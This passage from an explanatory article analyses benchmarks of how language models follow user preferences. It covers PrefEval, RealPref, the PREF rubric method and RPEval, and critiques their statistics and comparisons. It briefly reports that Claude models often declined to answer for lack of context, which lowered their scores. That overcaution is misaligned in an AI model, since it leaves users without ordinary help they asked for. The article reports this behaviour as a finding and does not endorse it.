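| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.0 | 86.8 | 92.2 | 77.7 |

With the reminder, Mixtral's lead over Mistral 7B grows from 4 points to 34 as the conversation gets longer. With retrieval, Mixtral has no lead at either length, and Mistral 7B is slightly ahead. Since retrieval does the searching for both models, Mixtral's advantage is probably that it is better at finding the preference in a long conversation. The results for implicit preferences at 70 turns support this. On persona-driven preferences, Mixtral scores 71.7% and Mistral 7B 40.3% with the reminder, compared with 58.7% and 64.5% with retrieval.

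The Claude models show part of the same pattern. Sonnet's lead over Haiku grows from 7 points to 38 with the reminder, but only from 7 to 15 with retrieval. Sonnet seems better at finding the preference and somewhat better at using what retrieval returns.

The better method at 70 turns depends on the model. Replacing the reminder with retrieval raises Mistral 7B's score by 27 points and lowers Mixtral's by 9. A test at ten turns would have shown almost no difference for either model.

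Each layer of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, contains eight parallel sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token through only two of them. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token, so it is larger than Mistral 7B by either count. Zhao and colleagues also used different releases of the instruction-tuned models, version 0.2 for Mistral 7B and 0.1 for Mixtral. Because the two models differ in total size, computation per token, tuning and architecture, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the mixture of experts. That would take a conventional model with the same training data and computation per token as Mixtral.

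### GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview

Zhao and colleagues tested four stronger models from 2024 on restaurant questions only. One of them, o1-preview, was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering. The table also includes Claude 3 Sonnet's scores on the same topic. All preferences are explicit.

| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, with reminder |
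| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | 96 | 4 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 98 | 5 | 23 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

The restaurant topic has only about 56 questions, so each answer changes the score by nearly 2 points, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Gemini's drop from 9% to 5% with the reminder at 300 turns is a difference of two answers. Restaurants are also one of the harder topics. Claude 3 Haiku averages 91.7% with the reminder at ten turns but gets 68% here, so these scores aren't comparable with averages over all 20 topics. GPT-4o's scores at 300 turns also need some caution, because the researchers list them in a table but write in the text that they skipped this test because of its cost.

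Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a second case of a stronger model gaining less from the reminder. It was newer and more capable than Claude 3 Sonnet, but with the reminder at ten turns it scores 45%, compared with 96% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Amazon Science's *PrefEval Benchmark*, the project's code page, ranks ten models by this score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes ninth and Llama 3 70B last with 37%, both behind Llama 3 8B with 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no self-criticism or retrieval scores, so its failure is harder to diagnose than Llama 3 70B's. Claude models in the study often declined to answer for lack of context, which may partly explain the low score.

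At ten turns without a reminder, o1-preview follows half of the preferences, while the other models follow less than a tenth. It still scores 98% with the reminder at 300 turns, when about 103,000 tokens separate the preference from the question. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reminder loses most of its effect on restaurant questions at that distance.

Zhao and colleagues caution that comparing o1-preview with the other models may be unfair, because its thinking phase may use more computation per answer. This matters when comparing how well models perform for a given amount of computation, but less to a user who only wants the answer to respect an allergy. A more basic problem is that nobody ran o1-preview with its reasoning switched off, so the comparison with GPT-4o can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other differences between the two models.

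Without a reminder, o1-preview's score falls from 50% at 10 turns to 14% at 300. With a reminder, it still finds nearly every preference at 300 turns, so the drop must come from failing to check for them. These scores suggest that a thinking phase gives a model room to check for preferences, much as self-criticism did for Llama 3 70B, but doesn't ensure that it checks.

### Reminders on models from 2025 and 2026

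RealPref provides the main evidence on later models. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 235B. In their reminder, they asked the model to recall the preference indicated in the conversation history, which is more specific than PrefEval's "earlier discussion".

The scores aren't comparable with PrefEval's percentages. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 grades each answer from 1 to 5 on three scales: awareness of the preference, how well the content fits the preference, and helpfulness. On 100 answers, its grades correlated at 0.88 with human judges' grades. An answer that never mentions or reflects the preference gets 1 for awareness, so here too a reminder can raise the score just by making the model mention the preference. The content scale better measures whether the user gets a suitable recommendation, although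 its top mark also goes only to answers centred on the preference.

Without a reminder, the two GPT-5 models follow preferences better than the others, by a much wider margin in writing than in selection. Their performance also falls at every step as the conversation grows or the preference becomes less explicit, except between the two implicit forms. For several other models, most of these declines are not statistically significant. Guo and colleagues suggest that those models made little use of preferences in writing to begin with, so their performance had little room to fall. The 2024 results were similar, with o1-preview in the GPT-5 models' place.

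A reasoning mode alone isn't enough to explain GPT-5's lead, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also have reasoning modes and trail the GPT-5 models when they have to write.

Llama 3.3 70B is among the models that did better on implied preferences with a reminder than on the original preferences without one, so not every later Llama of that size shares Llama 3 70B's weak response. The study includes no smaller Llama, so it can't show whether the reversal persists. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 235B both show the same improvement.

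The reminder also changes the length of some models' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers grow from about 638 to 931 tokens on average, while GPT-5 mini's stay at about 935. GPT-5 mini may already have been discussing the user's situation without the reminder. If the judge scores longer answers higher, it would overstate the reminder's benefit for DeepSeek.

A smaller experiment in the same study compares retrieval with Mem0, a system that stores condensed notes about the user instead of whole passages. Qwen3-235B wrote the answers. When the user had stated the preference directly, awareness was 4.45 with retrieval and 4.48 with Mem0. When the preference could only be inferred from experiences described over several sessions, awareness was 3.70 with retrieval and 4.29 with Mem0. Like a restatement, a condensed note can state a conclusion that the model would otherwise have to draw from the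 raw passage. But GPT-5 mini wrote the notes, so a stronger model may have done the difficult inference for Qwen.

Three 2026 papers test newer models on PrefEval, but their main comparisons test remedies other than reminders. *UPSHIFT* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B to test steering, which shifts a model's internal state in a direction associated with the user's preferences. Before steering, the model scores 78.4% on selection and 68.8% on writing. The 2024 models followed about 10% to 17% of preferences in writing at ten turns, so Qwen3-8B appears to follow preferences without a reminder far more often. The gap between selection and writing is also much smaller. That leaves less room for a reminder to help, though differences in conversation length and grading could account for part of the change.

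*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the older Qwen2.5-7B on conversations with 50 unrelated turns. The model follows 32.4% of explicit preferences and 25.9% of implicit ones. Retrieval raises these to 47.4% and 32.4%. The paper's own method, which trains the model to keep a short profile of the user as it reads, reaches 89.2% and 69.4%. The runner-up reaches 82.6% and 68.4% with a much larger Qwen model, so the ranking doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

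*From Volume to Value* (Lee, Kim and Gong, 2026) compares three small models under several kinds of retrieval, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. With ordinary search, the models score similarly, at 33.5% for Qwen3-4B, 27.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The paper's own method starts from a known list of the user's preferences, keeps only material relevant to one of them, and attaches a note on how to use it. This raises the scores to 61.9%, 65.6% and 78.0%. The models differ more with this method than with ordinary search, and the largest, gpt-oss-20b, gains the most.

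## PREF: building a rubric for one user and comparing it with a reminder

PREF, which Fu and colleagues published in August 2025, evaluates existing answers, while reminders and retrieval act on the model that writes them. PREF takes a question, a user's preference and an answer, and scores how good the answer is for that user. It doesn't need an ideal answer to compare against, which is useful because nobody can write one for every user and question.

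The paper also compares PREF with PrefEval's reminder and reports that PREF does better on all three models for which it has both scores. But the reminder was scored on a writing task and PREF on a selection task, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

PREF's design assumes that one exhaustive answer would suit every user if they all had unlimited patience. Because they don't, personalising an answer means deciding which parts matter most to the user and putting those first. This works for a user who cares more about price than atmosphere, but less well for one who dislikes fish, because extra detail won't make salmon nigiri a good suggestion. PREF handles such cases by letting the model add criteria as well as reorder them.

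### How PREF scores an answer

Call the question *q*, the user's preference *p* and the answer *a*. PREF then has three steps:

1. A model reads *q* and writes a general guideline *g*, which is a list of criteria *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ for a good answer to that question. It ignores the user's preferences at this stage.
2. A model reads *q*, *p* and *g* and turns the list into a personalised guideline *g*\*. It puts the criteria in order or gives each one a weight *w*ᵢ ≥ 0. If the general list has missed something that matters to this user, it adds a criterion.
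3. A model reads *q*, *p*, *g*\* and *a* and returns a score, *s* = Score(*a* | *q*, *p*, *g*\*).

Three different models could do these jobs, but Fu and colleagues use one model for all three in each experiment. When there are four candidate answers, PREF scores each of them and picks the one with the highest score.

The preference *p* appears in the third step as well as the second, so the scorer reads "I dislike fish" itself along with any criterion about fish in the rubric. In the terms used earlier, it gets both a restatement and a rubric. No formula turns the criteria into a score, so the scoring model decides how to combine them.

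The paper sets two scoring rules. The scorer must never excuse a factual error because the response fits the user, and an added criterion may not contradict a general one without justification. The experiments don't test either rule.

### The fish question with numbers

To see what each step can do, suppose the scorer marks an answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion and adds up the weighted marks:

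*s*(*a*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ(*a*)

Here *r*ᵢ(*a*) is the mark on criterion *i*, and the weights add up to one. One answer recommends salmon nigiri and describes it well, while the other recommends chicken katsu curry and barely describes it. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | General weight | Reweighted | Extended | Nigiri mark | Katsu mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
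| Gets the facts about the dish right | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 10 | 10 |
| Says what is in it | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Names a dish most Japanese restaurants serve | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 9 | 8 |
| Contains no fish | – | – | 0.50 | 0 | 10 |

With equal general weights, the nigiri answer beats the katsu answer by 9.33 to 7.33. A model personalising this list might reason that someone who dislikes fish cares about ingredients, and raise the weight of the second criterion. But the nigiri answer describes its salmon in full, so this widens its lead, with scores of 9.25 and 6.50. Only the extended list puts the katsu answer ahead, by 8.30 to 4.65.

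The new criterion can do this with a weight below 0.50. If it has weight *w* and the other three share the rest equally, the nigiri answer scores 9.33(1 − *w*) and the katsu answer scores 7.33(1 − *w*) + 10*w*, so the katsu answer wins whenever *w* is above one sixth. That kind of trade-off may be what the user wants for a dislike, but it's dangerous for an allergy. A weighted sum can let a very good answer containing peanuts beat a poor answer without them, so a pass-or-fail condition would be safer for allergies.

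PREF's actual scorer is also given the preference, so it might score the nigiri answer lower even with the reweighted list. If it did, the preference alone would have corrected the ranking. The experimental results are ambiguous in the same way.

### What the extra steps cost

For one question with four candidate answers, PREF needs six model calls, with one for the general guideline, one for the personalised guideline and four for the scores. A reminder in a multiple-choice test needs one call per question. On a test of 200 questions, PREF needs 1,200 calls, compared with 200 for the reminder.

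Because the general guideline depends only on the question, a developer can reuse it for other users. If *U* users ask the same question and each has four candidate answers, the total is 1 + 5*U* calls instead of 6*U*. For 100 users, that is 501 calls instead of 600. Reuse saves less than a sixth of the calls because most of them are for scoring. It also requires users to ask the same question, and people rarely phrase questions identically in a chat.

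The difference is larger if the aim is to give a user an answer. PREF doesn't write answers, so a model has to write the candidates first. Four drafts and six further calls bring the total to ten calls, while a model with a reminder writes its answer in one.

The number of calls doesn't determine the cost by itself, though. A scoring call involves only a short rubric and a short answer and needs to return little more than a number, whereas a reminder at the end of a 100,000-token conversation requires the model to process the whole conversation. PREF avoids that expense only if someone has already found the preference and written it down.

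PREF's extra calls give a developer a list of criteria to read and correct. Fu and colleagues suggest running PREF in automatic nightly tests, so that a team notices when a change to its chatbot makes the answers worse for some users. Six calls per question are manageable in nightly tests, and a reminder can't detect these changes.

### PREF against the reminder

Fu and colleagues tested PREF on a fifth of PrefEval, with 200 questions, 200 preferences and 800 candidate answers. One of the four answers to each question fits the preference. They report these accuracies, in per cent.

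| Model | Zero-shot | Reminder | PREF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 27 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 91 | 97 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 34 | 88 | 92 |

PREF also scores 98% with GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, for which the paper has no zero-shot or reminder score.

The personalised guideline beats the reminder by 8 percentage points for Llama 3 8B, which halves the number of errors, by 6 points for Llama 3 70B, which cuts errors by two thirds, and by 4 points for Haiku, which cuts them by a third. The paper describes these as relative gains of about 6% to 12%, but its figures give 4.5% to 9.5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that reminding a model of a preference is "helpful but insufficient", and that a personalised guideline substantially improves evaluation whatever the model's scale or architecture.

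With 200 questions, some of this could be luck. If both methods had 200 questions each, the standard error of the difference between accuracies *A* and *B* would be

√(*A*(1 − *A*)/200 + *B*(1 − *B*)/200).

The standard error for Haiku is 3.0 points, so its 4-point gain is about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. For Llama 3 8B, the standard error is 3.2 points and the gain is about 2.5 times as large. The 6-point gain for Llama 3 70B is also about 2.5 standard errors. Taken at face value, the two Llama gains are probably real and the Haiku gain is doubtful.

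### Where the reminder's scores come from

Fu and colleagues took the zero-shot and reminder scores from PrefEval instead of running the tests themselves, and they label the task "implicit multiple-choice". However, the chart of selection scores that Zhao and colleagues published covers only stated preferences. Its zero-shot scores for the three models are also higher, ranging from 41% to 92% depending on the length of the conversation, while those in the PREF comparison are all below 40%.

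All six scores do appear in another PrefEval chart, for the writing task. With choice-based preferences and a prompt of about 200 tokens, the shortest in the study, Llama 3 8B scores 27% zero-shot and 84% with the reminder. Llama 3 70B scores 37% and 91%, and Haiku 34% and 88%. Because all six match exactly, these are almost certainly the figures Fu and colleagues used.

The reminder scores and the PREF scores therefore measure different abilities. For the reminder scores, a model had to infer the preference from the user's earlier choice and write an answer to a new question, while for the PREF scores, a model was given the preference and graded four ready-made answers.

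The word "implicit" may have caused the mix-up. Zhao and colleagues use it for preferences that the user reveals indirectly, whereas Fu and colleagues use it for questions whose link to the preference is unstated, as when a user who says they dislike fish asks about Japanese food. That preference would count as explicit in PrefEval, because the user stated it. Fu and colleagues also assume that preferences are structured or short pieces of text, and leave noisy or implicit signals to future work. Even PrefEval's implicit conversations each come with the preference in plain words as a separate field, according to a copy of the benchmark's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a site that catalogues open-source software.

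PrefEval's other results for the same short prompts allow a better comparison. All the rows in this table except the last come from Zhao and colleagues, and the scores are in per cent.

| Task and kind of preference | Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing, choice-based | Zero-shot | 27 | 37 | 34 |
| Writing, choice-based | Reminder | 84 | 91 | 88 |
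| Writing, stated | Zero-shot | 65 | 74 | 77 |
| Writing, stated | Reminder | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| Selection, stated | Zero-shot | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Selection, stated | Reminder | 94 | 98 | 98 |
| Selection, stated | PREF | 92 | 97 | 92 |

On selection with stated preferences, the reminder scores higher than PREF by 2 and 1 points for the two Llama models and by 6 points for Haiku. The Llama differences are well within sampling error, while the Haiku difference is about three standard errors. PREF's lead over zero-shot, where the model picks an option with no reminder or rubric, shrinks from around 60 points to 7 for each Llama model and to zero for Haiku.

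This doesn't show that PREF is worse than a reminder. PrefEval's selection task gives models all four options together, so they can sometimes pick out the one that differs from the rest. PREF scores each answer separately, without that comparison. PrefEval's scores also cover all 1,000 preferences, while PREF's cover 200 of them.

It's also unclear which candidate answers PREF scored. PrefEval has one set of four options for its selection task and another in its choice-based conversations, and Zhao and colleagues call the second "multiple-choice implicit". The questions in those conversations are simpler, and the options tend to make the answer obvious. For the user who can't eat spicy food, they include "fiery curries" and "mild pasta dishes". If those were the candidates, PREF's test was easier than PrefEval's selection task.

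Fu and colleagues describe the reminder as a sentence placed before the question, but in PrefEval it comes after. The difference probably matters little in a prompt of 200 tokens, but anyone who repeats the comparison will need to choose one position and use it throughout. The repository that Ecosyste.ms describes includes a script for running the selection task with stated or implicit preferences, so adding a matching baseline wouldn't take much work.

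The 91% for Llama 3 70B and the 84% for Llama 3 8B are scores for writing answers in very short conversations, so they don't show how well either model chooses between options. In PrefEval's selection task, with the reminder and ten unrelated turns, the 70B model picks the right option 76% of the time and the 8B model 59%. But the 8B model does far better than the 70B model when they write answers after the same number of turns, so the larger model's trouble with the reminder seems specific to writing.

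The reminder raises every zero-shot score in the table, so the description "helpful but insufficient" is right that it helps. But these results don't show that it's insufficient, because in short conversations a reminder leaves only 2% to 6% of selection questions wrong, no more than PREF does. A reminder does fall short in longer conversations, as Llama 3 8B's 59% shows, but PREF hasn't been tested on that problem, since its models had the preference from the start and didn't need to search for it.

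### Separating the rubric from the preference

Fu and colleagues don't report a test of the scorer without a rubric, which would show what the rubric contributes. The scorer would get only the question, the preference and the answer, with a prompt such as "This user dislikes fish. Score this answer from 0 to 10." If Llama 3 70B reached 97% accuracy with that prompt, its rubric would have added nothing to its accuracy.

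The PREF paper reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. It dropped the personal stage, so the scorer used only the general guideline. For Llama 3 70B, accuracy was about the same without the personal stage (0.1 points higher). Each of the 200 questions is worth 0.5 points, so a difference of 0.1 can't come from a simple count of right answers.

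That result makes sense only if the scorer still had the user's preference. A general guideline for the fish question gives no reason to prefer katsu curry to nigiri, and PrefEval's questions tend to be ones whose obvious answers violate the preference, so a scorer without it would get many of them wrong. The ablation is therefore close to the missing control, except that it adds a general rubric. It suggests that Llama 3 70B reached about 97% accuracy using the preference and the general criteria, and that personalising the criteria did not improve its accuracy.

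Accuracy rose with the personal stage for the other three models. The ranking measure described below improved for all four. The scores themselves became more accurate for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, but barely changed for Haiku and Llama 3 70B. Fu and colleagues suggest that those two already apply something like the user's weights without a written list.

PREF concludes that the personal stage helps smaller models most. For example, Llama 3 8B with the personal stage does about as well as Haiku without it. The other models fit this pattern less well. The paper groups GPT-4.1 Mini with the larger models and Haiku with the smaller ones. By that grouping, scores improved for one smaller and one larger model and hardly changed for one of each. The sizes of GPT-4.1 Mini and Haiku aren't public, so the evidence for the pattern comes mostly from comparing Llama 3 8B with Llama 3 70B.

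The full method beat the borrowed reminder scores on all three models, but personalising the rubric made no difference to accuracy on one of them. That last result does not fit well with the claim that a personalised guideline improves evaluation at any scale.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, PREF's first step produced 1,986 general criteria for the 200 questions, and the second step added 153 (7.7% as many). With Llama 3 70B, the first step produced 1,893 and the second added 241 (12.7%). Fu and colleagues take this to mean that the general list already covers most of what matters and the second step makes targeted fixes.

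Many of the added criteria rule something out. The researchers searched for words such as "dislike" and "avoid", and found them in 25.5% of GPT-4.1 Mini's added criteria and 5.8% of Llama 3 70B's. Almost none of the general criteria contained such words. A keyword search would miss a criterion such as "contains no fish", so the true shares are probably higher. These results fit the worked example, where only a new criterion could put the katsu answer first.

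But 153 added criteria can't cover 200 questions, so at least 47 of GPT-4.1 Mini's rubrics had none. PREF got only about four of the 200 questions wrong with this model, so it must have chosen correctly for at least about 43 of those 47. The general list may have contained a line such as "takes dietary needs into account", which the second step may have moved to the top. A scorer would use that line to reject salmon only if it knew that the user dislikes fish, and it knows that from *p*. So for roughly a quarter of the questions, PREF's correct choices probably depended heavily on the scorer seeing the preference text.

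A fair test would use the same questions, answers and scoring method throughout, and change only what the scorer reads.

| The scorer reads the question, the answer and | What this condition adds |
| --- | --- |
| The preference | A baseline that only restates the preference |
| The preference and a sentence asking the model to respect it | The effect of a reminder |
| The preference and the general criteria | The effect of having any rubric |
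| The preference and the personalised criteria | The effect of personalising the rubric |
| The personalised criteria without the preference | How much of the preference the rubric carries by itself |

With 200 questions and four answers each, this takes 4,000 scoring calls per model, plus 400 to build the guidelines. Running every condition on the same questions would make small differences easier to detect, because the analysis could look only at the questions where two conditions disagree. A sixth condition could pair the user's preference with criteria personalised for somebody else. If that worked almost as well as the user's own criteria, the benefit would come from the longer and more structured prompt.

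All of these conditions test selection. Testing writing would also require putting the criteria in the writing model's prompt and grading its output.

### How well the scores separate the answers

Accuracy measures only whether the right answer ranked first. Fu and colleagues also measured how far the scores were from an ideal in which the right answer gets 10 and the other three get 0. They used mean squared error, the average of the squared differences from those targets, so lower is better. The table also includes nDCG, a ranking measure for which 1 is perfect.

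| Model | Accuracy | Mean squared error | nDCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 6.62 | 0.974 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 92% | 5.27 | 0.990 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 1.87 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 98% | 2.19 | 0.9996 |

All four models have a far lower mean squared error than the 18.75 that a scorer would get by giving every answer 2.5. Llama 3 8B and Haiku put the right answer first equally often, but Llama's scores are further from the targets. According to the paper, these two models have higher errors because they sometimes score wrong answers too generously.

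Because the target for wrong answers is 0, a scorer can rank the answers correctly and still have a high error. In the worked example, the extended rubric ranked the answers correctly but gave the nigiri answer 4.65 because that answer was accurate and well described. If all three wrong answers scored 4.65 and the right one 8.30, the mean squared error would be about 17, hardly better than the error from giving every answer 2.5. To get a low error, the scorer must give almost nothing to an answer that breaks the preference, however good it is otherwise. Llama 3 70B's error of 1.87 means that it gave the wrong answers an average of at most about 1.6 out of 10.

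So the best scorers on this measure treat the preference almost as a pass-or-fail test, and the general criteria can have little influence on them. That's sensible on PrefEval, where one answer fits the preference and three don't. But PREF is also meant to balance general quality against the user's wishes, and this remains mostly untested. Testing it would require candidate answers that fit the preference but contain errors or leave out something important.

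The ranking measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives a right answer in position *k* of a list a credit of 1 ÷ log₂(*k* + 1), then divides the sum of the credits by the highest possible total. The paper describes joining the scores from all the questions before computing nDCG, which produces a single ranking of 800 answers, 200 of them right. The reported results fit that description. If the researchers had computed nDCG for each question and averaged the results, a model with 92% accuracy could have reached at most 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.63 = 0.970, where 0.63 is the credit for a right answer in second place. Haiku's 0.990 and Llama 3 8B's 0.974 are both higher.

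Pooling makes the numbers look better. Even shuffling the 800 answers at random would give an nDCG of about 0.74, and mistakes far down a long list lower it very little. The pooled measure is useful for testing whether a score of 7 means the same for a question about hotels as for one about food, but accuracy is a better measure of how often the right answer comes first for a particular user.

### Checking the order of the criteria

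The last experiment tests whether the second step puts the right criteria at the top. Each question in PrefEval comes with a short explanation. Fu and colleagues had a model rank the general criteria twice, once using the user's preference and once using this explanation. They treated the ranking based on the explanation as correct and measured how well the other ranking agreed with it.

| Measure of agreement | GPT-4.1 Mini | Llama 3 70B |
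| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson's *r* | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Spearman's *ρ* | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Kendall's *τ* | 0.56 | 0.35 |

All three measures are 1 for identical orders and average 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's *τ* is the easiest to interpret, because it compares the criteria two at a time. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + *τ*) ÷ 2, or 78% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 68% for Llama 3 70B. A list of ten criteria has 45 pairs, so about 35 would be in the same order for GPT-4.1 Mini and 30 for Llama 3 70B, compared with 22 or 23 by chance.

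Zhao and colleagues generated PrefEval's explanations with Claude 3 Sonnet, and they explain why a question is hard to answer without violating the user's preference. For the user who avoids silicones and wants a makeup primer, the explanation notes that silicone-based primers are common and that the assistant must recommend one without silicone. The PREF paper incorrectly describes these explanations as human-written accounts of why an answer is appropriate.

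That text repeats the preference, so the experiment gives a model two versions of the same information and checks whether it orders the criteria similarly. Agreement shows that the model is fairly consistent when the wording changes, but not that the order matches what a person would care about.

Some of the agreement may not depend on the user. If the model tends to rank "gets the facts right" near the top and "is polite" near the bottom, any two of its orderings will be similar. Swapping in an explanation written for a different preference would show how much of the correlation comes from this tendency.

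Fu and colleagues also conclude that PREF's scores follow human judgements of personalised quality more closely than other methods do, but their experiments don't include people rating the answers. They measure accuracy as PREF's agreement with the option that PrefEval marks as correct. In the choice-based conversations, a language model wrote the options, one to fit the preference and three to violate it.

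## RPEval: when the preference does not apply

A user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks an assistant for audio to help them fall asleep. The preference is real and it concerns audio, but applying it would spoil the answer. PrefEval has no cases like this, so a model that applied every preference to every request would do well on it. RPEval, a benchmark that Xueyang Feng and colleagues published in January 2026, tests whether a model can also leave a preference alone. (They are a different group from Feng, Ma and Chersoni.)

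The researchers give each preference one of three labels, depending on the request.

| Label | Effect on a good answer | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore | The preference adds nothing or makes the answer worse | Likes blue, asks for a reading list |
| Support | The preference improves the answer, but general suggestions are welcome too | Likes spicy food, asks for a restaurant |
| Dominate | An answer that goes against the preference is wrong | Is vegetarian, wants to order food |

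The RPEval paper classes all 3,000 of PrefEval's examples (1,000 preferences, each in three forms) as "dominate". In RPEval, 5,012 of the 8,255 examples fall under "ignore".

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote about 800 everyday requests and then several preferences to fit each label for each request. It also revised and graded the results, and the researchers kept the roughly 8,000 that got full marks. Two people then labelled about 1,000 of these without seeing GPT-4.1's label, and both agreed with it 91.8% of the time. Anyone who disagreed then read GPT-4.1's reasoning, and the example was kept only if everyone who had disagreed accepted that they had been wrong. Every final label is therefore GPT-4.1's, though people have checked those in the test set.

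In the simplest test, 150 requests come with one preference each, 50 for each label. Another 150 requests come with several preferences, 803 in total. The preference is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to search for it. In an implicit version, a short conversation reveals the preference.

### A reminder to judge relevance

In RPEval's selection task, the model picks one of the three labels. In its writing task, the model answers the request, and GPT-4.1 judges whether the answer treats the preference as the label requires.

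Zhao and colleagues used a reminder that assumes the preference applies, whereas RPEval leaves that for the model to judge. In the selection task, RPEval's reminder instructs the model to decide "whether and how to use preferences". In the writing task, it adds that some preferences may not suit the context and that the model can ignore them.

The researchers compare this reminder with a basic prompt and with step-by-step reasoning. The basic prompt already tells the model to refer to what it knows about the user, so it isn't zero-shot in the sense used so far. In the writing task, the step-by-step prompt goes further and tells the model to combine the user's preferences with the situation and give a tailored answer. Both prompts therefore encourage the mistake that the test is designed to detect.

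The table shows the percentage of "ignore" preferences that each model handled correctly when the user had stated them. The last column shows results for RP-Reasoner, the researchers' own method, discussed below.

| Task | Model | Basic prompt | Reminder | Step by step | RP-Reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 6 | 33 | 66 |
| Selection | DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 38 | 42 | 70 |
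| Selection | GPT-4.1 | 26 | 28 | 46 | 70 |
| Selection | GPT-5 | 6 | 12 | 28 | 50 |
| Writing | Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 38 | 2 | 78 |
| Writing | DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 72 |
| Writing | GPT-4.1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 70 |
| Writing | GPT-5 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 72 |

People picked the right label for 86% of these preferences, and guessing among the three labels would get 33%. With the reminder, only DeepSeek-V3 beats guessing, at 38%. The models lean towards using whatever preference they have, and they do much better when a preference should dominate, where GPT-4.1 scores 96% with the reminder and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 both score 82%.

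The reminder helps a little in selection but not in writing. Its largest gain, 16 points for DeepSeek-V3, is only eight requests out of 50.

GPT-4.1's 26% with the basic prompt is odd, because GPT-4.1 wrote these preferences to fit the "ignore" label and gave them full marks. One difference is that, when grading the examples, it had a detailed standard for when each label applies. The test prompts define "ignore" only as acting on the current task and disregarding past preferences, without specifying when to do so.

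A later experiment suggests that clearer instructions matter. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, translated RPEval from Chinese into English and tested four newer models with between 8 and 31 billion parameters. They asked each model to choose between two labels, "apply" and "suppress", and explained that "suppress" covers preferences that are irrelevant, inappropriate or at odds with what the user wants. The models suppressed 74% to 81% of the preferences they should have ignored. Guessing between two labels would get 50%, and the models differ from those in the original test, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wording alone. But the very low scores in the original test are clearly not a fixed limit. Lu and colleagues and *BenchPreS* (2026) tested relevance instructions on other current models.

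The newer models could decide correctly whether a preference applied, but they still used the wrong preferences when they wrote. Jang and colleagues had a judge score each answer from 1 (no leakage of unwanted preferences) to 10 (heavy leakage). On stated preferences, the four models averaged between 8.1 and 8.9, although they were prompted to consider which information was relevant.

To find out why, the researchers measured the odds that a model would label a preference "apply" rather than "suppress". They then changed the prompt to have the model also answer the request after labelling the preference. This raised the average odds of "apply" by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, depending on the model, before the model had written any of the answer. The odds didn't rise when the second task was only to print "Task completed." The models remained about as good at distinguishing preferences that applied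 from those that didn't, so having to write an answer seems to have lowered the threshold for using a preference.

### Filter bubbles and redundant advice

The RPEval judge also rates each answer for five kinds of error, from 0 for none to 5 for very severe. Its overall severity ratings agree closely with those of two people (weighted kappa 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two of these kinds of error are typical of over-personalisation.

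A filter bubble is an answer that follows the preference to the exclusion of everything else. In one example, a parent who likes high-protein food asks for fresh, healthy dishes because their child has started to enjoy vegetables. GPT-4.1 suggests chicken and vegetable rolls, tofu stew, a vegetable omelette, a beef salad, and edamame stir-fried with shrimp. The dishes are fine, but each includes extra protein that the parent didn't ask for.

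The redundancy error is milder. The answer completes the task but adds material that serves only the preference. For example, when a user who enjoys beautiful table settings asks for a packing list for a camping trip with their dog, GPT-4.1 lists a lead, a harness and food containers, then adds stylish bowls to match the user's tableware and a mini vase for flowers. The user can skip those items, so the main drawback is a longer answer.

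The other errors are overlooking a preference that matters, giving impractical advice, and repeating the preference for no reason. Impractical advice can be the most dangerous. When a user who enjoys challenging routes asks for a family drive with children, GPT-4.1 recommends a gravel road and a hike along an unrestored part of the Great Wall.

The RPEval researchers think that preferences have this pull because models reuse words already in the prompt. In their example, a user who likes a lively home full of people wants a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the stored preference, but became much more likely with it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports a more general form of this effect, in which a model gives a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random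 one. This may explain why any preference in the prompt has some influence, but not why a model doesn't ignore the preference when it is out of place. The evidence about the cat also comes from a single example.

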